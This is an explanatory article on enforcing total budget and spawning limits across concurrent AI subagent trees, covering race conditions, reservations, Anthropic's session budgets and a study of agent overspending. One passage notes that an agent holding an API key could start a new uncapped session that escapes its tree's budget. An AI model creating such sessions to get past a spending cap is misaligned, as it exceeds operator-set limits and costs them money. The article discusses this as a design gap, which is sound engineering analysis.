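# Enforcing total limits on trees of AI subagents that run at the same time

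## Agent trees, the limits placed on them and how a limit is overshot

An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop with software that carries out actions for it. The model reads a task and either answers it or issues a tool call, which is one use of an outside function, such as reading a file, running a command or paying an invoice. The software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. *How the agent loop works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for the failing tests in a file to be fixed. The model runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass, which takes four requests to the model and five tool calls. The requests cost money because the companies that serve models charge by the token, a fragment of text about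 as long as a short word.

One of the tools available to an agent may start another agent, called a subagent. The subagent has its own conversation, makes its own requests to the model, and sends a final report to its parent, the agent that started it. If subagents have the same tool, they can start subagents too, so one prompt from a user can grow into an agent tree. The tree consists of the first agent, called the root, and all the subagents below it.

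Subagents run at the same time mainly because it is faster. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* gives the example of a code review in which one subagent checks style, one looks for security holes and one measures test coverage. Run together, they take only as long as the slowest one. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, an engineer used hundreds of agents in parallel to port the software project Bun from one programming language to another. The port produced about 750,000 lines of new code and took eleven days from first commit to merge.

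Hundreds of agents running at once can produce an unexpectedly large bill, but so can a few. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) recounts the case of a research system with four agents and no budget limit. Two of the agents got stuck in a loop of asking each other for clarification, nobody noticed for eleven days, and the team was billed $47,000.

Operators can set a spending cap on money or tokens, an action cap on tool calls, and a spawning cap on starting subagents. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give plausible examples: a procurement agent that may spend at most $500, an outage-response agent that may make at most 20 writes to live systems, and a research coordinator limited to 100 paid calls to outside services.

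People often confuse three kinds of spawning cap. A depth limit restricts the levels of nesting, a concurrency limit restricts how many agents run at once, and a lifetime limit restricts how many agents ever start. Only the lifetime limit bounds the total by itself. Under a depth limit alone, one parent can still start a thousand children, and under a concurrency limit alone, each agent that finishes makes room for another, indefinitely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has depth and concurrency limits by default but no limit on the total over a session, as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* states.

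### Why a limit on each agent does not limit the tree

The obvious way to control a tree is to put a cap on every agent in it. This does much less than it seems to. Suppose each agent may spend $5 and may start 5 children, and nesting stops 3 levels below the root. A full tree then has

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents,

and 156 agents at $5 each may spend $780. Every one of them has kept to its limit. Two more levels would make 3,906 agents and $19,530. The shape of the example is ordinary enough: five active children per agent is the default in the agent program OpenClaw, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, and three levels is the default in Claude Code.

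The user who typed "$5" presumably wanted an aggregate limit, a limit on what the whole tree does together. There are two basic ways to build one.

The first method is to take children's budgets out of their parent's. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires that each agent's own cost plus its children's budgets not exceed that agent's budget. If this holds for every agent, the whole tree stays within the root's budget. The proof starts with the agents that have no children. Each spends at most its budget, so a parent and such children together spend at most the parent's budget, and the same step repeats up to the root. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for LLM agents, implements the rule by subtracting a child's allowance from the parent's budget at handover, so that it can't be spent twice. An early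 version accepted negative allowances, which let a parent increase its own budget by delegating. The drawback of this method is that each agent's share can become very small. Splitting $5 equally among 156 agents gives each about 3 cents, and an agent that needs 10 cents has to stop even if its neighbours leave their shares unspent.

The other way is to keep one total for the whole tree and charge everything to it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent runtime that charges each expense to the agent that made it and to all its ancestors, so the root's account covers the whole tree. This avoids leaving money in the share of an agent that doesn't need it, but many agents now check the same total at the same time.

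### Two agents read the same remaining budget

An admission check tests whether the limit still allows a request or a spawn before it goes ahead. In the simplest form, software reads the total so far, compares it with the limit, lets the request through, and adds its cost to the total when it finishes. For example, suppose a tree with a $5 cap has spent $4.60, and two agents are each about to make a 30-cent request.

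1. The software checks agent A's request and reads the total: $4.60.
2. Before A's request has finished, the software checks agent B's request and reads the total: still $4.60.
3. A's request would bring the total to $4.90, which is under $5, so it passes.
4. B's request would also bring the total to $4.90, so it passes too.
5. Both requests run, both costs go into the total, and the tree has spent $5.20.

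The 20 cents are the overshoot, the amount by which the final total exceeds the limit. Some writing on rate limiting calls this an overdraft. Both checks were arithmetically correct, but the total they used left out in-flight requests, which have passed the admission check but whose costs have not yet been added. If all 156 agents in the earlier tree pass their checks while the total is $4.60, the final total is $51.40, about ten times the limit.

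This is an old problem in databases. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of simultaneous withdrawals that take a bank account below zero. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) traces real overspending by groups of subagents to the same problem.

For some quantities the repair is easy. A spawn counts as one spawn and a tool call counts as one tool call, whatever happens afterwards. The cost is known before the event, so the software can check the total and raise it in a single indivisible step, and the second agent then sees a number that already includes the first. (What the new subagent will go on to spend is another matter. The spawning cap counts heads only.)

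The price of a model request, by contrast, is only partly known when the request starts, because the input length is fixed but the model has not yet written the output. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's token use on the same task can vary more than tenfold between runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) gives a lower general figure, with the most expensive of four runs costing about double the cheapest, but even that is a large difference for anyone trying to promise a maximum.

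Ye and Tan list which limits their own system can enforce. They label limits on iterations and on calls to outside services "Full" and cost ceilings "Approx". Their monitor checks spending between steps, so it can stop the next request but can't stop the current one from being too expensive. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. This 40 percent overshoot was against a single agent's own budget, so a race between agents isn't needed to explain it. *GateTruth* (2026), a system for auditing chip-design benchmarks, has the same gap, because its agent loop checks the budget before a model request and after a tool call but never during either.

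Better forecasts of token use solve only part of the problem. When Ouyang and colleagues tested their forecasting method with GPT-5.4 on a set of software-repair tasks, its average error was about 144,000 tokens for forecasts of a whole task made at the start, and only about 65 tokens for forecasts of a single request made just before it ran. It is therefore clearly better to check the limit before each request. But the limit must hold even when a request uses far more tokens than forecast, and a small average error doesn't rule that out.

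### Setting money aside, and giving it back

To guarantee that a total limit holds, the software must know the most that each request can cost. Model services generally accept a ceiling on output length, so the software can calculate this maximum from the known input and the largest permitted output, provided the service enforces the ceiling. In reservation, the software sets the maximum cost aside before sending the request, so that no other agent can spend it. In settlement, after the request, it replaces the reserved amount with the actual cost.

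Telephone companies have long worked this way with prepaid customers. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, 2019), the internet standard for such systems, defines credit control as four steps: check that credit is available, reserve it, deduct what the customer used, and refund the rest. Zhang separates the first two steps for agents. A preflight check rejects a request too big for the budget but holds nothing, so only the reservation, which holds the maximum until settlement, closes the race.

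In the example above, A's request reserves 30 cents, leaving 10, and B's request fails its check. If A's request ends up costing 8 cents, then 22 cents sat unused while it ran, even though B's request was refused. Allowance that stays unused while requests are being refused is called waste. It can be considerable, since the default method in Khan's software reserves 4 to 6 times what requests actually cost.

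A permit is a simpler device for limiting things that come in whole units. It is a single-use token that allows one unit. With 100 permits for 100 subagents, an agent must obtain a permit before starting a subagent, and spawning stops when the permits run out. No settlement is needed because each spawn uses exactly one permit.

All of this assumes that the total is missing only the requests in flight, but it is often missing earlier spending too. Metering lag is the time between an expense and its appearance in the total that the limit is checked against. If a tree spends $2 a minute and the total runs an hour behind, the check can keep passing requests until actual spending is $120 over the limit. The prepaid standard exists largely because ordinary network accounting had this weakness. It could report use once a service was under way, which Bertz rejects as insufficient where the operator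 must confirm that the customer can pay before the service begins.

Returning unspent money to the pool can also cause an overshoot, which Zhu and Wang illustrate with a budget of two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. The controlling program waits, treats A as failed, and returns A's unit to the pool, and B spends it. Then A's original payment goes through. Three payments have now come out of a budget for two, although each step was reasonable given the information available to the program that took it. Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the amount charged until there is proof of what happened, however long that takes.

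An operator must know that a whole tree has stopped before releasing everything the tree has reserved or declaring its bill final. This is difficult because an agent that looks idle may be about to receive a message that restarts it. In distributed computing, the task of establishing that every process is idle and that no message is on its way to restart one is called termination detection.

### No overshoot, no waste, no waiting

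Ideally, an aggregate limit would have three properties. The total would never exceed the limit, no agent would be refused while some of the allowance is unused, and no agent would have to wait while it checks the remaining allowance with other agents or a central counter.

No design can always avoid overshoot, waste and waiting. For example, two agents, A and B, might both want the last unit of budget but be unable to communicate. If both are allowed to take it, the tree overshoots its limit. If neither is, the unit is wasted. If the designer assigned it to A beforehand, B is refused even when A doesn't need it, and the unit is again wasted. The only alternative is for the agents to ask somebody and wait for an answer.

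Bailis and colleagues prove a general version. A database can keep a rule without coordination if and only if any two valid states that arose separately from a common starting point combine into another valid state. An upper limit on a rising counter fails this test. In the race, each agent separately goes from $4.60 to a valid $4.90, but the two combine into $5.20, which is over the limit. No implementation can keep a rule that fails the test without coordination and still satisfy the other requirements. Zhu and Wang reach the same conclusion for agents. If a shared unit that nobody owns can still be spent on both sides of a broken connection, it may be spent twice.

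The waiting matters more when the servers that must agree are far apart. Bailis and colleagues calculated from measured network delays that two servers in one data centre could agree on at most 1,125 transactions a second, while servers in Virginia and Oregon could agree on about 12. If each of the 156 agents makes a request every ten seconds, the tree needs about 16 checks a second. A counter in the same building can easily handle that rate, but it is too high for a counter that needs agreement across a continent for every check. Most agent trees run in one place and spend most of their time waiting for a model, so consulting a shared counter adds very little delay.

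Uncertain prices are harder to deal with, because even a perfect, instantaneous counter cannot show what an in-flight request will cost. Close to the limit, a designer who accepts no overshoot must either reserve the maximum and accept waste, or hold the next request until the current one finishes, which can leave an agent idle for seconds or minutes. The eight cases that follow range from agent products and cloud billing to distributed algorithms that predate language models by decades. They show which of the three aims each design gives up, and how much of it.

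## Anthropic's session budgets: one shared total checked between requests

Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service runs customers' agents on Anthropic's servers. A customer can set a spending cap for a session, which is one run of an agent and all the agents it calls. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a single total for the whole session, with no separate share for any agent. The service doesn't reserve money before a request, so no money is tied up unused and no agent has to wait for another agent's request to finish, but total spending can exceed the cap.

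### What counts towards the cap

Each agent in a session works in its own thread, a conversation with its own history. The service keeps a running total, called the list cost, of everything the threads use, priced at Anthropic's public rates. It prices tokens at the public rate for the model that served them, web searches at $10 per 1,000, and the session's running time at $0.08 an hour. When threads run at the same time, the service counts the overlapping time only once.

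A customer with a negotiated discount therefore reaches the cap before paying that amount. The total excludes money that an agent spends elsewhere, such as on a paid call to another company's database.

### What happens at the cap

Before each model request, the service compares the list cost so far with the cap. If the total is below the cap, the request goes ahead, regardless of what it will cost. Otherwise, the thread pauses. The service never interrupts a running request, so the request that crosses the cap finishes and its full cost is added to the total. In Anthropic's example, a session with a 50-cent cap pauses at 53 cents. Anthropic advises customers to treat the budget as a limit on starting new work and to leave room for one more request when choosing the cap.

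Each thread pauses when it next tries to make a request, so one may be idle while another is still receiving a long answer. If a thread's last request crosses the cap and also completes its task, the thread reports a normal finish, and only the session's status shows that the budget stopped the work.

When the session reaches its cap, some threads may be waiting for outside input, such as a person's approval of a tool call. The session still accepts approvals, refusals, tool results and interrupts, because these settle work already under way. It rejects new user messages, because they would start more work. The service records any tool result that arrives after the cap is reached but makes no model request in response.

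The check applies only to model requests, so a tool call in the model's last response can presumably still run. Operators can't rely on an exhausted budget to prevent a particular action.

A paused session keeps its files and conversation, and resumes automatically when the customer changes or removes the cap. The new cap may be higher or lower than the old one, but it must exceed what the session has already spent. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that writes a market report under a 10-cent cap. The agent ran ten web searches, and the session paused at 12 cents. The service rejected an attempt to lower the cap to 1 cent. After Avilla raised it to $5, the agent resumed the task without a new instruction and finished at $1.83.

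At a cent each, those ten searches would account for 10 of the 12 cents. Avilla describes the cap as counting only tokens, while Anthropic's current documentation includes searches, so it is unclear how much the searches contributed to this overshoot. Under the current rules, one response from the model can trigger a batch of searches, and the thread can incur the cost of the whole batch before its next check.

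A customer can attach a budget only when creating the session. They can raise it any number of times but cannot restore it after removing it. Avilla suggests that a supervising program could receive a notification when a session reaches its cap and decide whether to allow more. The final limit on spending would then depend on the supervising program's rules.

### Deriving the bound

Anthropic states that the overshoot is at most one model request per thread. To see why, let B be the cap, k the number of threads, and c the most that one request can add to the total, including any searches it triggers. Assume that each thread has at most one request in flight and that the total is updated as soon as a request finishes.

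1. Take the last request in the session to pass the check. Because it passed, the total at that moment was below B.
2. No request starts after it. The only costs still to come are those of requests in flight at that moment, including this one.
3. There are at most k of these, one for each thread, and each adds at most c.

Therefore

final total < B + k·c.

(The session's running time adds a little while the last requests finish, about 1.3 cents for ten minutes.)

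For example, take a $5 cap and 21 threads, one for the main agent and 20 for its subagents. Let the largest request cost 60 cents. That is the price of 50,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output on Claude Fable 5.2, at the rates in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The ceiling is

$5 + 21 × $0.60 = $17.60.

A session is unlikely to come close to this figure, because all 21 threads would have to pass the check while the total is just under $5, and all 21 requests would have to cost nearly the maximum. A smaller but still substantial overshoot is plausible. Agents spend most of their time waiting for a model, so most of them will have a request in flight when the total crosses the cap. If 15 threads have requests in flight that cost 20 cents each, the session ends about $3 over.

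The possible overshoot, k·c, does not depend on the cap. The same 21 threads could spend three and a half times a $5 cap, but they could exceed a $500 cap by only 2.5 percent, for a total of $512.60. The session budget is therefore fairly precise for a long, expensive job and very imprecise for a small job with many agents. An operator who must stay under a fixed amount can subtract k·c from it and use the result as the cap. In the example, the cap would be $7.40 for a limit of $20. No cap could guarantee a total under $10, because the in-flight requests alone could cost $12.60.

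### How large k and c can be

The bound is useful only if the operator knows k and c. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* gives a limit of 25 child threads at a time per session. The main agent brings the total to 26, which raises the ceiling in the example to $20.60.

Advisor threads and the threads in workflow runs don't count towards that limit. An advisor is a second model that the main agent can consult. In a workflow run, the agent writes a program that runs many more agents in the background. All these threads draw on the session budget, and workflow runs pause when it runs out, but requests already in flight add to the overshoot. If a workflow had 200 agents making 60-cent requests at once, those agents alone would put the ceiling at $125.

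The largest possible request also costs much more than 60 cents. Claude Fable 5.2 can take up to a million tokens of context and write up to 128,000 tokens of output, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A request that fills the context with 872,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output costs about $12.10, and somewhat more if the service also caches the input. With 21 threads and a $5 cap, the ceiling becomes about $259. Few requests come near that size, but a guarantee has to allow for them unless something else limits their length.

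Anthropic says the final cost lands "a fraction past the budget", which is accurate for one agent whose requests are small compared with the cap. With dozens of agents, the overshoot can be several times the cap and still satisfy the stated bound of one request per thread.

### Late records and several open requests

If usage enters the total late, step 2 of the derivation fails, because some requests have finished without yet being counted. Suppose that costs arrive a minute late and each request takes 20 seconds. A thread can then finish three requests that are missing from the total and start a fourth. With four uncounted requests per thread, the ceiling in the example rises to

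$5 + 21 × 4 × $0.60 = $55.40.

Anthropic says it prices a session continuously, which should keep this delay short. The delay could be longer in a system that takes its total from a billing report.

Step 3 fails if a thread can have several requests open at once. With three per thread, 63 requests could be open when the total crosses the cap, and the ceiling would be $42.80.

Starting more agents at the last moment does not break the bound. A new thread must pass the check before its first request, so a thread created after the total reaches the cap can't make any model requests. Reserving the maximum cost of each request in advance would remove the k·c term, but the service would then refuse some requests that would have fit within the cap.

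### The spending cap in the Claude Agent SDK

The Claude Agent SDK is a library that lets developers build Claude Code's agent loop into their own programs. Developers can set a spending cap on each query, which is a single call from their program that may lead to many model requests. Spending by subagents counts toward the cap. According to Anthropic, when the total reaches the cap, the query ends with an error, and Claude Code 2.1.217 or later also blocks new subagents and stops any still running in the background.

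Stopping background subagents is stricter than letting each one finish its request and pause. It may save part of the cost of unfinished requests, although it can't recover what they have already used. A query can still exceed its cap. For a query with a $5 cap, Anthropic tells developers to expect a final cost "at or above" $5.

One user tested the cap by setting it to $0.01 and asking Claude Code for a 2,000-word essay on bees. The run ended with a budget error after costing about $0.084, more than eight times the cap. The model had written only 48 tokens. The request had about 32,000 tokens of input, and storing 11,699 of them in a cache, where later requests could read them more cheaply, cost about $0.073.

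This overshoot involved one agent and one request, so neither a race nor a metering delay explains it. The check allowed the request because the total was still zero, below the one-cent limit. But the input alone was certain to cost more than a cent, even at the lower rate for cached tokens. A check that added the price of the known input to the total would have refused the request before it cost anything.

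The test result also contained a token count of zero. According to Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, the total cost includes the response that crossed the budget, but one of the usage fields leaves it out. A developer who used that field to measure overshoot would have found no overshoot.

The SDK's total is also less reliable than the one in Managed Agents because software on the developer's machine estimates costs from a bundled price table. The estimates can differ from the actual bill when prices change. If prices rose by 20 percent and the table stayed the same, a $5 cap would stop a query at about $6 of real spending.

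Resuming a session also resets the budget, because Anthropic counts only the current call's spending against the cap. A developer who starts a session and resumes it three times can spend $20 under a $5 cap, plus each call's overshoot. Within a single call, the command that clears the conversation also resets the budget.

### Many sessions, each within its cap

Managed Agents has the same weakness on a larger scale. A customer can save a deployment, a configuration that starts sessions, for example on a schedule, and give it a budget. The service copies this cap to every session that the deployment starts, and no total covers them all. With a $20 cap, 100 sessions may spend $2,000 between them before any overshoot. If each of them has 21 threads and 60-cent requests, the ceiling for N sessions is

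N × (B + k·c) = 100 × ($20 + $12.60) = $3,260.

Session budgets have the same problem as per-agent limits, because each new session adds its own allowance. The rate limit on creating sessions does little to contain this. Anthropic's *Reference* gives a limit of 300 create requests a minute for an organisation. If a program used all of them to create sessions with $20 caps, it would add $6,000 of allowance every minute. Only the organisation's own spending limit would then restrict the total across sessions.

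An agent with a working API key and network access could also start a new session itself. Budgets are optional, so the new session might not have one, and its spending would not count toward the original session's total. The cap covers a whole agent tree only if every agent in the tree runs inside the same session.

### Models without a price

A dollar cap requires a price for every model in the tree. Managed Agents does not create a session with a budget if any agent listed for it uses a model without a public list price. If such a model is used later, the session can pause as if it had reached its cap, and the budget cannot be changed. To continue, the customer has to remove the budget, which permanently leaves the session without a cap.

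In Docker Agent, a program for running agents from a configuration file, a model without a price adds nothing to the money total, according to Docker's *Budget*. The run can therefore continue indefinitely without reaching its spending cap, although the software shows a warning and users can supply a price or set a separate cap on tokens. Managed Agents avoids this unlimited spending but may stop useful work when it can't measure the cost.

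### A counter that resets

Docker Agent's budget resembles Anthropic's in most other respects. Agents that share a budget draw on one total, which the software checks between turns. Docker acknowledges that a turn in progress can therefore exceed the limit, and its sample message shows a run that stopped at $0.0312 with a cap of $0.03.

However, the program keeps the total only in memory, so restarting the server resets it to zero, even if the user resumes the same conversation. With a 50-cent cap, a session in which the server restarts ten times can cost up to $5.50 (eleven budgets), not counting any overshoot. Docker Agent saves the conversation's past costs to disk with its history, but does not include them in the new count.

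## The Token Budgets study: why concurrent subagents overspend a shared budget

Claude Managed Agents and Docker Agent check the total before a request but don't include what that request will add, so a session can overspend by one request per thread. Reserving the most a request could add before sending it should prevent this. In June 2026, Khan tested the idea by giving three subagents one small shared budget, with and without reservations. Khan also collected public reports of agents overspending in ordinary use.

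### The incident catalogue

Khan searched the GitHub issue trackers of 21 agent projects, including LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and Claude Code, for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit". The search produced 110 entries, of which 63 are confirmed overruns. In another 28, maintainers acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken. The rest are 14 requests for such features and 5 borderline cases.

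One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days because a fault made Claude Code repeatedly compress its conversation history. In a third case, a component that monitored an agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single request.

Khan sorted all 110 entries into eight clusters by cause. Retry loops are the largest cluster, with 27 entries, followed by missing or wrong cost figures, with 22. Two clusters of 13 entries each cover runaway growth, one of the conversation context and the other of stored data. Missing budget features account for 12 entries, and delegation to several subagents accounts for 11, from six projects. Settings that the software silently ignored and images that used far more tokens than expected account for 6 entries each.

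A second person classified the entries without seeing the first set of labels. The two agreed well on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa for the eight causes was only 0.44, partly because a retry loop and a delegation fault can look alike, so the figure of 11 is approximate. The 11 were also counted from all 110 entries, so some may be feature requests or acknowledged gaps instead of confirmed overruns.

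The catalogue is good evidence that overspending recurs in separately developed projects. It doesn't measure how often agents overspend, because Khan chose projects partly for having cost complaints and nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular projects selected without regard to cost and found relevant entries in 12. This check doesn't measure frequency either, because a project with one complaint about a single bad run counts the same as one that overspends daily.

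Khan found no case in which a safeguard stopped an overrun before any user had paid for it. People rarely report overruns that were prevented, so this is only limited evidence against safeguards. The paper's dates are also inconsistent. Khan dates the two searches that produced 109 of the entries to summer and autumn 2025, but counts 15 entries from 2026.

### Three subagents and 60 units

For the experiment, Khan wrote a minimal version of the delegation fault in which three subagents each make one request to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. The software estimates each request at 31 thousandths of a cent, but each actually costs 23. A budget of 60 therefore covers two requests but not all three, which cost 69.

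The first version keeps the total in an ordinary shared variable in a Python program. Python runs the three subagents on one thread of execution and switches between them whenever one has to wait. A run goes as follows:

1. The software checks the first subagent's request. The estimate of 31 fits within the 60 units left, so the request goes out.
2. While the first subagent waits for its reply, the program switches to the second. The total is still zero, so the second request passes the same check.
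3. The third request passes for the same reason.
4. The replies arrive, and the software records 23 units three times. The total is 69.

This overshoot of 9 units, or 15 percent, occurred in all 30 runs. Waiting for a reply between checking the budget and recording the spending was enough to cause it, even though no two subagents ever ran at the same instant.

The second version adds a reservation and a lock, which lets only one task at a time run a section of code. The first subagent takes the lock, reserves 31 units and releases the lock before sending its request. Only 29 units remain, so the software refuses the second and third subagents. Khan also tested two versions in Rust, a language with unusually strict rules about which parts of a program may use a value. In one, the parent divides the budget equally among the subagents beforehand. In the other, the subagents share a locked budget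 with reservations, as in the second Python version.

| Version | Budget | Subagents that ran | Total spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split equally | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split equally | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

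The 30 runs of each version are close to one run repeated 30 times, because Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers. Two of the four results with no overspending were guaranteed. With a budget of 100, three requests at 23 units fit whatever the software does. The last version had a much shorter prompt that used 1 unit, so the three requests would have used only 3 units even without a lock. The software in that version did admit one subagent and refuse two, as the Python version did. Only the locked Python version and the split at 60 units really tested the cap, and neither exceeded it.

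### Why the reservation holds the total

In the locked version, the reservation matters more than the lock. If the software locked only the check and still recorded each cost after the reply, all three requests would pass as before.

This matters for any product that advertises a single safe counter. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, tracks a token budget in one ledger shared by all the threads in a run. The software updates the ledger in indivisible steps, so simultaneous updates can't overwrite each other. But a ledger of tokens already used has the same gap as the unlocked Python version unless the software also reserves tokens for unfinished requests.

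The proof that reservation works is short. Let B be the budget, S the cost of all finished requests, and R the sum of the reservations still open. The software admits a request with reservation r only if

S + R + r ≤ B,

and it makes the check and the reservation in one indivisible step. When the request finishes, its reservation leaves R and its actual cost joins S. If no request costs more than its reservation, this can only lower S + R or leave it the same. So S + R never exceeds B, and when the last request finishes, R is zero and S is the final total.

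Khan proves essentially this, under the assumption that every estimate is high enough. But a slightly low estimate doesn't ruin the method. Suppose a request can cost up to e more than its reservation, and at most k requests are open at once. At the last admission, S + R is still within B, and the only costs missing from it are the excesses of the open requests. Therefore

final total ≤ B + k·e.

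With 21 threads, 60-cent requests and no reservations, a session could exceed its cap by $12.60. If reservations are never more than 5 cents short, it can exceed the cap by at most $1.05.

The proof also requires S to be correct, but the software usually takes each actual cost from the usage figures that the model service returns, which can be wrong. Khan cites four reports by users of Pydantic AI, another agent framework, of missing or incorrect usage figures. When a service reports too little usage, settlement returns too much money to the budget, and later requests spend it again.

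Khan simulated this with 1,000 sessions at each level of error. When the service reported half the true usage, 666 sessions went over budget. When it reported a fifth, all of them did, by 138 percent on average. Comparing the software's total with the true bill every three requests reduced that average to 23 percent. A cancelled reply creates a similar problem, because the final usage figure may never arrive. As with Zhu and Wang's lost reply, the remedy is to keep the reservation charged until the true cost is known.

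### Splitting the budget or sharing it

The split version refused all three subagents because each had a share of 20 units and needed to reserve 31. A better estimate wouldn't have helped, because each request actually needed 23 units, which was still more than its share. The parent had enough for two of the requests.

The shared version admitted one subagent. Its request used 23 units, which left 37, enough to reserve another 31. Refused subagents could not retry in the test. If they could have, a second one would have run, for a total of 46 units, the most that the 60-unit budget allows.

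More generally, suppose n subagents each need to reserve r. A shared pool admits as many at once as fit into the budget, which is B/r rounded down. An equal split admits all n if B is at least n·r and none if it is less. In Khan's test the dividing line is 93 units. At 93 both methods admit all three subagents, but at 92 the pool admits two and the split none. (Schemes that let holders transfer their shares, which the next section covers, soften this considerably.)

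The difference grows when subagents make many requests. Khan added a shared pool to Rig, a Rust library for building agents, and ran four subagents with a joint budget of 5 cents. They made 11, 4, 6 and 2 requests, 23 in total, and spent 4.00 cents. Because each request reserved between five and six times its actual cost, an equal split of the budget would have allowed each subagent about two requests at those prices, or about 8 in total.

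The pool served whichever subagent asked first, so one made 11 requests and another only 2. A split protects each subagent's share, which an operator may prefer if every part of a job has to finish. With a split, the parent can also divide the money just once, whereas a pool needs a counter that all the subagents can reach.

### What the type system adds

Most languages let a programmer give the same budget to two subagents. Khan's Rust library makes this a compile-time error by giving budgets an affine type, which means the program can use each budget value at most once. Spending money uses up the budget value and returns a smaller one, while delegating uses it up and returns two that add up to the original.

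Khan translated the racy Python code into Rust in three ways. One passed the same budget to two subagents, one tried to copy it, and one used the parent's budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three. Concordat prevents the same reuse, but only at runtime.

The rule lets a program discard a budget without spending it. A stricter kind of type, called a linear type, would require the program to account for every budget. Khan considered that unnecessary because a lost budget can only make the program spend less than it was allowed. This is reasonable for a spending limit, though the money in a discarded budget counts as waste.

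The type system doesn't lower the total any further. Arithmetic at run time enforces the cap, and the locked Python version enforces it equally well. With a single agent there is no race to prevent, and a four-line Python counter using the same estimates also stayed within budget in all 30 runs. The type system protects against a programmer who forgets the lock or puts the reservation in the wrong place. That seems worthwhile, since the unlocked code looks correct and works when the subagents run one after another.

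Code can bypass this protection by creating a new budget, if it has permission to, or by contacting the model service directly. The compiler's guarantee also covers only one program, so subagents on several machines would need a shared reservation service, which Khan outlines but did not test. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust, so for most existing agent software the practical lesson is to reserve budget before sending a request.

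### The price of a safe estimate

A safe reservation needs an upper limit on the input as well as the output. Khan's default method estimates the input from the request's length in bytes, which normally exceeds the number of tokens, and doubles that estimate for Anthropic's models. The doubling is justified because some requests with complicated tool definitions contained up to 1.88 times as many tokens as the estimate before doubling.

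Reservations varied widely around the overall figure of 4 to 6 times actual cost given earlier. Over 5,190 requests, the mean was 6.2 times actual cost and the median was 2.5, so most reservations were moderate and a minority were very large relative to actual cost.

The Rust library never overspent, but in some tests it let the agent do little or no work. Khan separately tested a single agent stuck in a retry loop, comparing several tools under a cap of about half a cent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CrewAI, which limits the number of steps and doesn't count money, let the agent spend almost 14 times the cap. Two tools that check the cost after each request let it spend 168 percent of the cap. With the Rust library, the agent spent nothing, because even the first request was too expensive to reserve. On OpenAI's and Groq's services, it spent 12 and 34 percent of the cap, respectively.

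An adaptive version of the estimator reduced the median reservation to 2.1 times actual cost without adding any delay. The software can make closer estimates by having the model service count the input before it sends the request. OpenAI's *Get input token counts* documents a function for this. With such counts, Khan reduced reservations to between 1.0 and 1.1 times actual cost, but each reservation took an extra 0.9 to 1.7 seconds. An agent that makes 200 requests in a row would take about three to six minutes longer.

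These ratios can't hold for every job, because counting the input exactly doesn't make the output any more certain. For example, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 might have 10,000 tokens of input and an output limit of 32,000. At the prices given in the previous section, the input costs 8 cents and the largest possible output costs $1.28, so the reservation is $1.36. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the request costs 12 cents, and the reservation was about 11 times the actual cost even though the input count was exact.

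In this example, each request reserves $1.36, so a $5 pool can have only three requests open at once, although 41 would fit at their actual cost. The software returns the surplus as each request finishes, so the reservations mostly just delay the other subagents. At the end, less than $1.36 is left unspent. If the $5 were instead split equally among ten subagents, each would get 50 cents, which is too little to reserve a request, and none could start.

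Lowering the output limit to 4,000 tokens cuts the reservation to 24 cents and lets 20 requests run at once. But the service will cut off any answer that needs more tokens, and the operator still pays for the partial answer.

Some budget planners avoid large reservations by using a typical maximum. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) chooses a group of agents to fit a budget before the work starts. It assumes 500 input tokens per request and takes the longest output in 50 sample tasks as the upper limit. This is sensible for planning, but longer outputs will almost certainly occur eventually. If new tasks resemble the samples, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one of the next 100 outputs is longer than all 50 sample outputs. A cap that must never be exceeded therefore needs a limit that the service enforces.

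### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for it even when the service hides it. Khan gives the length of this hidden text as 5 to 50 times that of the visible answer. The paper excludes reasoning models from its guarantee on the grounds that services bill for reasoning tokens without counting them towards the output limit. If that were so, no reservation based on the limit would be safe.

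Current documentation contradicts this. According to OpenAI, the max_output_tokens setting limits all the tokens a model generates, including its reasoning. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes the equivalent setting for Claude as a hard cap on thinking and answer combined. The limit applies to each request separately, so an agent that makes ten requests during a task has ten such limits. A per-request limit is enough for reservation, because the software reserves money for one request at a time.

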